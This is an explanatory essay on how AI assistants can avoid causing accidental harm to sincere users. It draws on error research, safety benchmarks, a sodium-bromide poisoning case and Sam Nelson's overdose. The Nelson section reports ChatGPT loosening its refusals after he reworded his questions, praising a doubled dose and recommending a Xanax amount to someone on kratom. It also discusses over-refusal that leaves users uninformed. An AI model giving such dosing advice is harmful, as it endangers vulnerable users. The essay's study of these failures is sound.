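# How AI assistants can help well-meaning users who might cause harm by accident

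## What accidental harm is and how it differs from misuse

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI. Many of them ask practical questions, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together, how to replace a light fitting, how to remove a stain, or whether a website has a security hole. Most mean well, but some lack the knowledge, skill or permission to do what they have in mind safely. An answer that would serve an expert well can lead them to hurt themselves or someone else by accident.

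A *sincere user* is someone whose stated purpose is true and who intends no harm. *Accidental harm is* injury, damage or loss to the user or others that the user did not intend. *Misuse* is the use of an assistant by someone who intends harm. Both can cause the same kinds of injury, but they differ in what the user was trying to do.

Accidental harm doesn't fit clearly into the usual categories of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Giving a sincere user false information counts as a malfunction. But an assistant can also accurately answer a question that rests on a *false premise*, such as the mistaken belief that two substances are interchangeable, or give instructions that are correct for a trained person but dangerous for a beginner. In those cases nobody acted maliciously, and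 it is hard to call the assistant's response a malfunction.

### Four people, one question

Suppose four people ask an assistant how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The first wants to poison a relative, and the second wants to hurt himself. The third has a bad toothache, knows the limit on the label and has decided to exceed it. The fourth has been taking two cold remedies without noticing that both contain the painkiller.

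Only the third and fourth are sincere users. The first intends to harm someone else. The second intends to harm himself, so he needs a response closer to crisis support than to safety advice. The third knowingly takes a risk, hoping nothing will happen. The fourth is heading for an accident because of a mistake.

The definition excludes the first two people, but an assistant still has to consider them because all four may type the same words. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the same answer to a question about a sleeping medicine may harmlessly inform most people but endanger a user with depression. If nothing in the wording distinguishes the second person from the fourth, the assistant will respond to both in the same way.

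### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Researchers who study human error in aviation, medicine and industry draw finer distinctions, most of which come from the British psychologist James Reason. He defined an error as a planned activity that fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance. He separated failures of execution, where the plan was sound, from failures of the plan itself.

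A *slip* is an action that goes wrong even though the plan is right. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) retells Reason's own example from his memoir, in which a howling cat distracted him while he was making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. A *lapse* is a failure of memory. Reason's example, in the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* of his book *The Human Contribution*, is coming home to find the letter you meant to post still on the hall table.

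A *mistake* is a bad plan carried out correctly. Someone who washes a wool jumper on a hot cycle because hot water gets cotton clean does what he meant to do, but ruins the jumper. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a mistake as doing "the wrong thing believing it to be right". Reason divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. Washing the jumper on a hot cycle is a rule-based mistake, in which a person applies a familiar rule where it does not hold. Knowledge-based mistakes happen in new situations, where the person has no rule to apply and has to improvise.

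A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure, like standing on a swivel chair to change a bulb because the ladder is in the garage. HSE stresses that violations are usually well-meaning and rarely malicious. According to Darby, Reason explains that people cut corners because the benefits are immediate, the drawbacks are remote, and most of the time nothing bad happens.

The man with toothache is committing a violation and the man with two cold remedies is making a mistake, but the two categories can overlap. In Reason's account of Chernobyl, the operators broke safety rules on purpose, partly because they did not really understand the physics of the reactor. A person can knowingly take a risk and still badly misjudge its size, as many amateurs probably do.

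Amateurs are especially prone to mistakes. According to HSE, slips and lapses happen in familiar tasks that people do without thinking, and training cannot eliminate them. Mistakes tend to happen when the task is new or the person never learned to do it correctly. An assistant can correct a mistake with a sentence of explanation, but explanation does little to prevent a slip. The better remedy for slips is to set up the task so that one wrong movement does no damage.

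Reason also held that mistakes are "much harder to detect" than slips. People usually catch an error by noticing that what happened differs from what they intended. Someone who puts cat food in a teapot can see the error immediately. When the plan itself is wrong, every step matches the intention, so the person notices nothing wrong until the outcome, which may come much later with a slow poison or an overheating cable.

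The experimental support for this is decent but thin. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reviews a 1984 experiment by Allwood in which sixteen people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. Participants caught 87% of their errors of execution and 52% of their errors of method. Rizzo and colleagues got a more mixed result in a 1987 experiment with a database task. In one condition, participants missed 32% of their knowledge-based mistakes and only 5% of their slips and lapses. In the other, they missed 18% and 16%. In both conditions, they caught rule-based mistakes about as well as slips. So knowledge-based mistakes seem the hardest to catch, and they are the kind to expect from someone attempting a task for the first time.

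Alexander's own data, 245 incident reports from airline crews, show no significant difference between slips, lapses and mistakes in who noticed the error. But pilots seldom report a slip that they correct at once, so the reports can't establish whether there is a difference. Where Alexander could identify who caught the error, about three-quarters of the time it was someone other than the person who made it, most often an air traffic controller. An amateur working alone in a kitchen or garage has no controller or co-pilot to catch his errors, so if he describes his plan to an AI assistant, the assistant may be the only outside check on it.

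### Why a filter for bad intent lets these users through

Many of the safeguards that developers have built are poorly suited to preventing accidental harm because they look for bad intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, explains that the models behind ChatGPT traditionally learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent, and calls this approach brittle. In the paper's main example, two prompts asked for the same technical information, and OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the other.

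Separate filters can also judge requests by intent. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) includes instructions for a classifier that screens prompts. The classifier must first work out the intent behind a request, especially whether it is safe or harmful, and then use that judgment to label the prompt. A woman trying to unblock a drain might be about to combine two products that should never be mixed. Her intent is safe, and the classifier would already be right about that, so reading her intent more accurately would not protect her.

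Tests of model behaviour can also leave out the user's *competence*, meaning the knowledge, skill and equipment a person has for a particular task. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a benchmark that presents each task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. Only the intent varies between versions; the type of task and its complexity stay the same. This is a careful design for measuring how models respond to intent, but it doesn't account for competence. The desired response to the benign version is full assistance, so a complete set of expert instructions counts as the right answer to a well-meaning beginner.

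A filter that reacts to hazardous subjects as well as hostile purposes will stop some people who were about to have an accident, but it will also stop electricians, nurses and chemistry teachers. *Over-refusal* is declining a request that the assistant could have answered safely. It can also make people less safe, because a person who gets no answer may go ahead without one.

Two ideas offer a middle ground between full help and no help. A *safe completion* is an answer that gives as much help as safety allows. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 to produce such answers by judging the content of its output instead of the user's intent. They were mainly concerned with users who hide bad intent, but the change also suits sincere users, whose intent was never the problem. *Harm reduction*, an older approach from public health, makes a risky activity safer without first requiring people to stop.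 It is most useful to people who have already decided to take the risk.

### What a person behind a counter can find out

A pharmacist or a hardware shop clerk can find out relevant facts without waiting for the customer to mention them. A pharmacist who hears the painkiller question can see roughly how old the customer is and whether she is swaying on her feet. He can also read the packet, check her other prescriptions and ask who the tablets are for. A clerk can see that both bottles are in the basket, or that the customer has brought in the wrong part.

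A text assistant usually works from what the user types. Craig Smollin, a medical director at the California Poison Control System, argues in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns* that AI assistants can explain what a substance is but cannot safely evaluate an exposure, because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. This is an expert's judgement, but he made it while promoting his own service, and he cites no test of assistants. Poison centre specialists work by telephone, so they cannot see the caller either, but they know what to ask and ask it before they advise.

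Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much the missing context matters. They put health and finance questions to three leading models of 2025 and had another AI model rate each answer's safety twice on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a detailed profile of the person asking. For the most vulnerable users, who had combinations of problems such as debt, isolation and illness, the rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the rater saw the profile.

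Kempermann and colleagues then added as many as five personal facts to each question, as a forthcoming user might. The models' answers improved, but the rating for the most vulnerable users rose to only almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a rater who knew nothing about the user. The researchers did not check the AI rater against human experts, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The user profiles also describe vulnerability, which differs from incompetence at a task.

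None of this is a fixed limit of the technology, because an assistant can ask questions and users sometimes share more than a shop assistant would see. According to KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, 41% of people who use AI for health advice have uploaded personal medical information such as test results. The harder problem is that users choose what to mention, and someone who does not know that a second medicine matters has no reason to bring it up.

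### How many people ask

The best figures concern health. In a KFF poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, 32% had turned to AI for information or advice about physical or mental health in the past year (29% for physical health and 16% for mental health). The margin of error was three percentage points. In a second poll by KFF (2026), of 2,480 adults in May, 29% consulted AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey by West Health and Gallup of more than 5,500 adults, in which one in four used AI for this purpose.

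When an assistant declines to help, "ask a professional" is weak advice for someone who came to it because no professional was available. In the first KFF poll, 65% of users said that wanting quick information was a major reason for using a chatbot, but 19% named the cost of seeing a provider, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, that last figure was 38%. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other provider, and roughly four in ten did not.

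Comparable figures for questions about wiring, household chemicals or computer security are hard to find. The health polls show that many people ask chatbots important personal questions, but they don't measure how often people ask about these other topics or how often any such conversation leads to an accident.

### Four fields

Amateur chemistry, medicines and drugs, home electrical work and amateur security testing each make a different piece of information hard to get.

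In amateur chemistry, the user often does not know that a hazard exists. One man gave himself bromide poisoning after a conversation with ChatGPT led him to replace his table salt. He could hardly have asked for a warning about a danger he had never heard of. Such errors are almost purely knowledge-based mistakes, and anyone who knows the subject may be able to spot the false premise in the question.

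People generally know that too much of a medicine or drug is dangerous, but not how much is too much for them, given their age, weight, illnesses and whatever else they have taken. Reason's chapter includes the example of a junior doctor who does not know that patients with kidney disease need an adjusted dose. Knowing violations are also common here. The death of Sam Nelson, a student who had asked ChatGPT about combining drugs, shows how badly advice to someone already taking a risk can go.

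Home electrical work adds a danger the assistant cannot see. The user may describe the job honestly and the general instructions may be right, but the wiring behind the wall may be old, damaged or improvised by a previous owner. A photograph helps only with the parts it shows. Slips are also more dangerous in this field, because one wrong movement near a live conductor can kill a person whose plan was sound.

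Unlike in the other three, any harm from amateur security testing typically falls on whoever owns or depends on the system, rather than on the user. Whether the testing is legitimate depends on *authorisation*, which is permission from a system's owner to test its security within stated limits. A technically skilled learner may still be wrong about that permission, believing for instance that good intentions are enough, or that a company that invites reports of security flaws has agreed to any kind of test.

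## When the user does not know the hazard exists: amateur chemistry

Amateur chemistry includes much more than experiments in home laboratories. Someone who pours two cleaning products into the same toilet is doing chemistry, and so is someone who swaps one salt for another in the kitchen, though probably neither would call it that. People who don't think of a task as chemistry have little reason to look up its chemical hazards.

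### Three months of sodium bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, August 2025) describes one of the best-documented accidents of this kind. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he did not report taking any medicines or supplements. The doctors admitted him because his blood chemistry looked abnormal. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water that staff offered him, and within a day he was seeing and hearing things that weren't there. After he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic.

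He had in fact been poisoning himself with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months in place of table salt (sodium chloride). His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, roughly 230 times the upper limit of the normal range (0.9 to 7.3). The resulting illness, *bromism*, was common in the early twentieth century, when many sedatives and other remedies contained bromide, but few doctors see it today.

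As he improved, he told the doctors he had also recently had acne, small red growths on his skin, tiredness, poor sleep and slight unsteadiness. He spent three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after leaving he was stable without the antipsychotic.

A routine blood test had made the diagnosis harder. The usual test for chloride gives a falsely high reading when the blood contains a lot of bromide, so the man's chloride appeared too high even though he had avoided it for three months. The doctors suspected bromide only because the electrical charges in his blood did not balance as they should and Poison Control helped them rule out other causes.

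### How a mistaken belief became a poisoning

The man knew, correctly, that too much table salt is bad for people. He was surprised that everything he read was about cutting down on sodium and not chloride, the other half of the compound. He had studied nutrition at college, and he decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride. His first false premise was that he could do without it. The body needs chloride to maintain healthy blood volume and blood pressure, as Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* (2025) points out.

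A second false premise was that a substance that can replace another in chemistry can also replace it in food. Bromine sits just below chlorine in the periodic table, and their ions, bromide and chloride (the charged forms found in salts), have the same charge and a similar size, so one can replace the other for some purposes, such as cleaning. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, a later article about the same patient, this resemblance also makes bromide toxic, because bromide passes through the channels that chloride uses in nerve cells and so disrupts normal brain activity.

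A question such as "what can replace chloride?" doesn't reveal any of this, because it doesn't mention eating. An assistant can give an answer that is accurate for a chemist, and a man planning his meals can read it as dietary advice. Without a warning, he can't tell that the answer isn't about food.

After he acted, he saw no sign of his mistake for a long time, because bromide builds up gradually in the body and each step had gone as he planned. By the time his symptoms were serious, they included paranoia. He suspected that he was being poisoned but blamed his neighbour, and the bromide was impairing the judgement he needed to identify the real source.

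He was trying to be healthier, so a plain statement that people should not eat bromide would probably have stopped him at any point before he fell ill.

### What nobody knows about the conversation

The doctors never saw the man's chat and had only his account, which he gave while recovering from psychosis. They accept that they will never know for certain what ChatGPT told him. They think he used version 3.5 or 4.0, based on the timing, and both are long out of date.

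They asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with, and its answer included bromide. The reply noted that context matters, but it included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which they presume a medical professional would ask. ChatGPT could therefore give this type of answer at the time, but the man may not have received one. He may have mentioned food, or he may have had a warning and ignored it.

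Some press accounts are more definite than the evidence allows. Gizmodo's *Man Follows Diet Advice From ChatGPT, Ends Up With Psychosis* reports that ChatGPT apparently told him the swap was safe, which the case report does not say. *Diagnostic dilemma* says the doctors' test question was about removing chloride from the diet, but by the doctors' own account, they asked only what could replace chloride. The wording matters because an assistant that recommends bromide to someone asking about his diet has made a gross error, whereas if nobody mentioned food, the answer may have been correct chemistry and the failure was in not asking or warning.

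It is also unclear how much difference ChatGPT made. In *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Dr Packer argues that any psychiatrist would ask about earlier paranoid tendencies in a man who distilled his own water. Packer also recalls treating a man who got bromism without AI, by drinking six or seven bottles a day of a stomach remedy that then contained bromide. Eichenberger and colleagues record that the ChatGPT user had an extremely restrictive diet and several vitamin deficiencies.

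The man's bromide level was so high that none of this casts much doubt on bromide as the main cause of his illness. But he was determined to remove chloride from his diet, and he might have found bromide in a textbook or through a search engine even without an assistant. The case is good evidence that an assistant can contribute to such an accident, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) uses the case to argue that harmful chatbot advice is unusually difficult to study because no record of it exists outside the AI company's platform. That leaves nothing for the treating doctor to correct or for regulators and researchers to examine. In this case, the doctors learned that ChatGPT was involved only after days of treatment, when the patient was lucid enough to explain what he had done.

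When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case in 2025, a spokesperson pointed to terms of use under which people should not rely on ChatGPT as a sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. The spokesperson also said the company trains its products to encourage users to seek such advice. A general notice is not much help to someone with a specific false belief. The man's theory about chloride made sense to him, and he would not have learned from the terms of use that it was wrong.

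### The same question in October 2026

More than a year after the case report came out, Sam Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, along with the five most common health questions that people ask AI (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, 2026). None repeated the bromide error. Illingworth called the answers "good" but complained that they left out important points, and that these "holes were invisible."

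This looks like real progress, though it is one writer's informal test. Nobody has the man's original wording, so any retest has to reconstruct it. Newspapers around the world also covered the case, so the chatbots' training data may well include it. A test using an equally dangerous swap that never made the news would convince me more.

### Testing whether models notice a hazard

Omissions are harder to test for than errors, because the tester has to decide in advance what a good answer should include. The SAGE-Eval benchmark does this with 104 safety facts from health, safety and regulatory authorities. According to *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), each prompt touches on a safety fact only indirectly, and the model passes if it raises the fact anyway. In one example, a parent asks for a snack recipe using whole cherry tomatoes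 for a 20-month-old. The parent hasn't asked about choking, just as the man with the salt hadn't asked about poisoning.

The benchmark tests each fact with several prompts. Each response passes or fails according to a panel of AI judgements, and the results give a pass rate for each fact. The *safety curve*, S(τ), is the share of facts whose pass rate is at least τ. Suppose one model warns about every fact, but only half the time, while another always warns about half the facts and never about the rest. Both average 50%, but at τ = 1, where a fact counts only if the model warns every time, the first model scores zero and the second scores 0.5. This difference matters to users because they usually ask a question once, in their own words.

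The researchers also test models with harmless prompts on the same subjects, to catch those that have only learned to refuse. In their instructions, they tell the model that refusing leaves the user uninformed about the risk.

An AI model can overlook even a notorious poison if the rest of the question looks ordinary. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) swapped toxic substances into medical research questions. One question asked whether sarin, a nerve agent, improved patients' health more than support for managing their own illness. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, replied that the two were about the same and that both groups had improved. The researchers suspect that the model's strong expectations about such questions overrode the actual wording. Nobody would sincerely ask this question, and one example doesn't show how common the failure is. Still, if a model can overlook sarin, it could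 also overlook a less famous chemical in a question about cleaning or cooking.

The closest figures for an error rate come from medicine. A study published in the *Lancet* in January 2026 tested whether chatbots would accept fabricated claims. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of them, and the least reliable accepted more than half. The newspaper notes that companies have since updated many of these models, so current ones may do better. The gap also means that a user's safety depends partly on which chatbot he uses.

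Tests of laboratory safety often use multiple-choice questions matched to workplace rules. A model that does well on them knows a good deal about chemical hazards, but the test questions make it clear that there is a hazard to find, unlike the questions of an amateur who doesn't know the hazard exists.

### How common household accidents are

Unlike bromism, accidents with cleaning products are common. US poison centres handled nearly 2.1 million human exposures in 2024, 77.8% of them unintentional, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*. An exposure is a reported contact with a substance, whether or not it caused an injury. In 83% of cases the effect was minor at most, and 0.3% of unintentional exposures had a major or fatal effect. Household cleaning substances were the most common category for children aged five and under, with 87,031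 cases, and the fifth most common for adults, with 74,838.

Most of the children's accidents have little to do with questions to an assistant, because they happen when a toddler finds a bottle. Rebecca McAdams and colleagues estimate in *Pediatrics* that US emergency departments treated 240,862 children of this age for injuries from household cleaning products between 2007 and 2022, or about 15,000 a year, according to HealthDay. Bleach accounted for 30% of the injuries.

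Toxic gas from mixed cleaners is closer to the kind of accident that a good answer could prevent. In *Trends in chlorine and chloramine gas exposures*, Atalla, Shulman and colleagues (2024) counted 85,104 reported exposures to these two gases from 2015 to 2022. The annual number rose by 61%, from 8,385 to 13,503, with the biggest jump between 2019 and 2020. They think pandemic cleaning habits probably explain much of the rise. About 85% of the exposures happened in the person's own home. Most were unintentional and mild, but 619 people needed critical care and 26 died.

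Not all of that gas came from mixed cleaners. ALiEM's *What toxic gas is created by mixing these two household products?*, a teaching article for emergency doctors, reports more than 5,300 chlorine gas cases nationally in 2023 from mixing household cleaning products. The Virginia Poison Center received nearly 2,500 calls about cleaning products in 2025. Its director, John Downs, told Mia Stephens of VCU Health that most involve everyday tasks, as when someone mixes products and then has trouble breathing.

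These figures do not separate people who had consulted an AI assistant from those who had not. They also combine people who did not know of the danger with people who had read the label and thought it exaggerated, and only the first group acted on a false premise. But many people do want to check. America's Poison Centers (2026) counted 285,736 requests for information in 2024, in addition to the reported exposures. Some such questions presumably now go to chatbots instead.

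### What a good answer adds

When a question involves a hidden chemical hazard, an AI assistant should find out the user's purpose, correct the false premise, name the danger and explain what to do if exposure has already happened. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example of the first step. A user shows an AI system called SAFE-PRO a photograph of a chlorine-based disinfectant and an acidic toilet cleaner, and asks it to follow the instructions on the labels. Mixing the two would release toxic chlorine gas, but the user doesn't say whether they plan to combine them.

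SAFE-PRO asks whether the user wants to use only one of the products or mix them, and adds that mixing them "can be extremely hazardous". When he replies that he wants only one, SAFE-PRO gives the normal instructions for that product. He learns of the hazard even if he never answers the question, which he would not have done from a vague "what do you mean?". The developers picked this example to present their system, so it is a better guide to what a good answer looks like than to how often assistants give one.

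An assistant doesn't always have to ask about the user's purpose before answering. If someone asks what can replace chloride, it can say that bromide does so in some products and add that nobody should eat it as a salt substitute. A chemistry student can read the warning in a few seconds, and the man with the dietary theory learns that he shouldn't eat bromide. Telling people which combinations are dangerous so that they can avoid them is ordinary safety advice, and Anthropic's guidance for Claude uses a question about household gases as an example. Asking first makes more sense when the right answer depends heavily on the user's purpose.

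The warning should also address the belief behind the question. If the assistant had told the man only to avoid bromide, he might have looked for another replacement for chloride. He also needed to hear that his body requires chloride, so he should not try to eliminate it.

Some users will ask for help after the harm has begun. A person who has been eating bromide should stop, contact a poison centre and tell the doctors exactly what he took, since the usual blood test can mislead them. If someone is coughing over a bucket of mixed cleaners, the assistant should tell him to leave for fresh air before it asks what he was trying to clean, because ALiEM's first priority is to get the patient away from the source.

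In the United States, the Poison Help line (1-800-222-1222) is free and open 24 hours a day. An online tool, webPOISONCONTROL, also gives a recommendation for each case. In Minnesota, 3,545 people used it in 2024, while specialists managed 43,660 cases by telephone, according to the Minnesota Regional Poison Center's *Annual Report 2024*. Anyone who collapses or is struggling to breathe needs an ambulance first.

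## When the safe amount depends on the person: medicines and drugs

The man who ate sodium bromide was wrong about what kind of substance it was. With medicines and recreational drugs, people more often don't know how much is safe for them. Leaflets, textbooks and AI assistants give amounts that suit most people, but those amounts can still harm some individuals.

### Why an average dose can injure one person

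A drug's effect depends largely on how much of it is in the blood. When someone takes a medicine regularly, its average level settles at

C = (F × D) / (CL × T)

where D is the dose, T is the time between doses, F is the fraction that reaches the bloodstream, and CL is the *clearance*, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug in a given time. The label gives D and T, but CL varies from person to person. If someone's kidneys or liver clear a drug half as fast as the average patient's, the same tablets at the same times produce twice the level. Slower clearance also means that the drug takes longer to reach its final level, so a patient may feel well for days while it is still climbing.

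Clearance often falls with age, and many older people have lost kidney function without noticing. Newborns have immature livers and kidneys. The same amount of a drug also spreads through less fluid in a small child than in an adult, so doctors set many children's doses by weight.

The safe amount of a drug can also depend on what other drugs a person takes. Valproate, an epilepsy medicine, slows the breakdown of another, lamotrigine, and roughly doubles its level in the blood. A lamotrigine dose that suited a patient for years can therefore become too high in the week she starts valproate. Some combinations are dangerous even though neither drug affects the other's level. Alcohol, opioids and benzodiazepines (a family of sedatives that includes Xanax) all slow breathing, and a person can die from taking them together in amounts he would have survived separately.

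*Tolerance* is the body's adaptation to repeated use of a drug, which makes the same amount feel weaker. It fades during a break, so someone who then returns to their old amount can overdose. Tolerance can also develop faster to a drug's pleasant effects than to its effect on breathing, so a user's report that they hardly feel the drug any more is poor evidence that a larger amount would be safe.

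An assistant can ask about all of this, but users may not know the answers. Although most adults know their weight, few could give a recent figure for their kidney function, and someone who buys tablets from a dealer may not know what is in them.

### Measuring errors at home

Liquid medicines add a step where people make mistakes. Doctors calculate a dose in milligrams of drug, but parents measure it in millilitres of syrup, so they have to divide the milligrams by the strength of that particular product. If the pharmacy switches to a syrup twice as strong and the parent keeps giving the same volume, the child gets double the dose. A parent measuring with kitchen spoons can also triple the dose by using a tablespoon instead of a teaspoon.

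*Out-of-Hospital Medication Errors Among Young Children in the United States* (Smith et al., 2014) counted 696,937 errors involving children under six in reports to US poison centres between 2002 and 2012. That is about 63,000 a year, excluding errors that nobody noticed or reported. In 27% of cases the child had received the same medicine twice.

In *Liquid Medication Errors and Dosing Tools* (2016), Yin and colleagues asked 2,110 parents at children's clinics to measure nine doses each, and counted an error whenever the amount was more than 20% off. About 84% of the parents made at least one error, and 21% measured more than double the right amount at least once. The odds of an error were more than four times as high with a dosing cup as with an oral syringe. A 20% error is harmless with most medicines, but parents might well make larger errors at home at night with a feverish child than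 they did in a quiet clinic.

Double dosing is usually a lapse, such as when one parent doesn't know or forgets that the other has already given the medicine. Explaining the medicine won't prevent that, but an assistant can suggest writing down every dose. The assistant is more likely to catch an error of strength or units, provided it asks what is printed on the bottle before calculating a dose. A photograph of the label would often be enough. In Lassen News, the California Poison Control System advises calling about duplicate doses and adult doses given to children. Its specialists often help callers deal with the problem at home.

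### Sam Nelson's conversations with ChatGPT

Sam Nelson, a psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died of an overdose on 31 May 2025, aged 19. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) gives the fullest account of his conversations with ChatGPT. It draws on eighteen months of chat logs that his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave the news site.

On 19 November 2023, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects, would give him a strong high. He said he could find little information online and didn't want to take too much by accident. ChatGPT declined to give any guidance and told him to consult a health professional, so he learned nothing more about the danger. He replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

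ChatGPT's later answers were very different. In February 2025 he asked whether he could safely combine a high dose of Xanax with cannabis, and ChatGPT said firmly that it wasn't safe. He changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", and after a short exchange ChatGPT recommended a type of cannabis and a limit for the Xanax.

Nelson was not always candid. According to SFGATE, he often presented his questions as theoretical, and sometimes gave orders. In December 2024 he asked what amounts of Xanax and alcohol would kill a man of a given weight, and told ChatGPT not to dodge the question. Someone planning suicide could have typed the same words. His parents describe his death as an accident, and his mother says he was trying to use ChatGPT to stay safe.

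On 17 May 2025 a friend typed into Nelson's account that he had taken a huge amount of Xanax the night before. ChatGPT called it a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours of questions from the account, ChatGPT's answers became steadily more accommodating. It still warned about the amounts, but it also explained how he could lower his tolerance so that a single tablet would affect him strongly, and it said Xanax could relieve nausea from kratom. Nelson, who had apparently mixed the two, asked whether the combination could blur his vision. He added that he didn't want to hear about the dangers because he didn't want to worry.

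ChatGPT mentioned that the drugs could be depressing his nervous system, but said that what he felt was normal and would probably wear off, which it did. Craig Smollin, the poison-control toxicologist, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers and would have said the worry was justified.

ChatGPT also helped Nelson plan sessions of getting high on cough syrup, including a playlist. When he said he might double the amount next time, it praised him for "showing good harm reduction instincts", using the term to approve a larger amount. This advice seems to date from 26 May, nine days after the Xanax emergency, judging by PPC Land's summary of the later lawsuit, *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026).

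On 30 May Nelson and his mother visited a clinic, where staff gave him a number to call for a psychiatric appointment. Shortly after midnight he told ChatGPT how much kratom he had taken, and at 12:21 a.m. he asked whether a small amount of Xanax would help with the nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and said to take Xanax only if he hadn't taken other depressants such as alcohol. It then said Xanax could calm his body and smooth out the end of the high. It recommended that he sip cold lemon water, lie propped up, and take a specific amount of Xanax if the symptoms felt intense. It offered more help, perhaps with another sedating medicine, if he still felt sick after an hour.

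His mother found him that afternoon with blue lips, and paramedics could not save him. The toxicology report listed the cause of death as a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which probably slowed his breathing until he suffocated. His blood alcohol was 0.125%, about one and a half times the usual US legal limit for driving.

### What the lawsuit adds, and OpenAI's reply

Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, Nelson's stepfather, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 May 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT was a defective product. Their complaint covers more of the history than the press had reported, but the plaintiffs chose what to include, and no court has ruled on it.

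According to the complaint, ChatGPT was still refusing to answer Nelson's drug questions in April 2024. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, the following month, and ChatGPT allegedly began giving him "personalized suggestions based on the experience Sam indicated that he wanted", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges the chatbot told him how to obtain illegal drugs. According to PPC Land, the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded Nelson's severe substance use disorder, and that his messages rose from a few dozen a month to about 1,400.

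In the last conversation, ChatGPT reportedly said that mixing sedatives to reach a drowsy, nodding state is "how people stop breathing". It allegedly did not tell Nelson to get medical help when he later described blurred vision and hiccups, which can accompany shallow breathing.

Some public statements go further than the evidence. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from the family's lawyers, one of them says ChatGPT recommended the combination without even a basic warning that it could be fatal. The logs contain a warning that the combination was dangerous, and so does the complaint, according to Gizmodo's *Family sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT’s advice led to son’s overdose death*. The complaint makes a narrower criticism, quoted in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*,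 that ChatGPT did not tell Nelson the combination "would likely kill him".

The lawyers also call the recommendation unprompted. Nelson asked about Xanax that night but not how much to take, so "unprompted" describes the recommended amount more accurately than the choice of drug. He may well have got the idea of taking Xanax from ChatGPT, which had told him two weeks earlier that the drug could help with this kind of nausea.

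SFGATE and PPC Land report the same number for the quantity of kratom, but SFGATE gives it in grams and PPC Land in milligrams, a thousandfold difference. Grams are far more plausible. If a published article can get the unit wrong, so can someone typing a message while intoxicated.

OpenAI has called the death heartbreaking. When SFGATE first approached it, the company declined to answer detailed questions on the record, but said it designs its models to give factual information, handle harmful requests safely and encourage people to seek real-world support. After the lawsuit, spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Insurance Journal that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, and that the company has kept strengthening its responses with expert input. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

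It is unclear how much ChatGPT's final answer contributed to Nelson's death. He had been drinking, which ChatGPT had told him in that answer to rule out before taking Xanax. He may also have taken 7-OH, a much stronger relative of kratom that he had asked about at the start of the conversation. He had used these drugs heavily for months and might have taken the Xanax regardless of what ChatGPT said. But he asked before he took it, or at least before he took more, and ChatGPT gave him an amount.

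### How a warning can make a danger seem managed

In its final answer, ChatGPT correctly identified the interaction between kratom and Xanax, called it dangerous and gave alcohol as a reason not to go ahead. It would have passed a test that checked only whether a model could identify that interaction.

The problem is that ChatGPT followed its warning with a specific amount. A warning alone leaves the reader to decide what to do, but a reader who is also given an amount can reasonably assume that whoever wrote the answer has weighed the danger and worked out how much is safe. ChatGPT had done neither, because it did not know what else was in the user's blood. Smollin said he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to someone using kratom.

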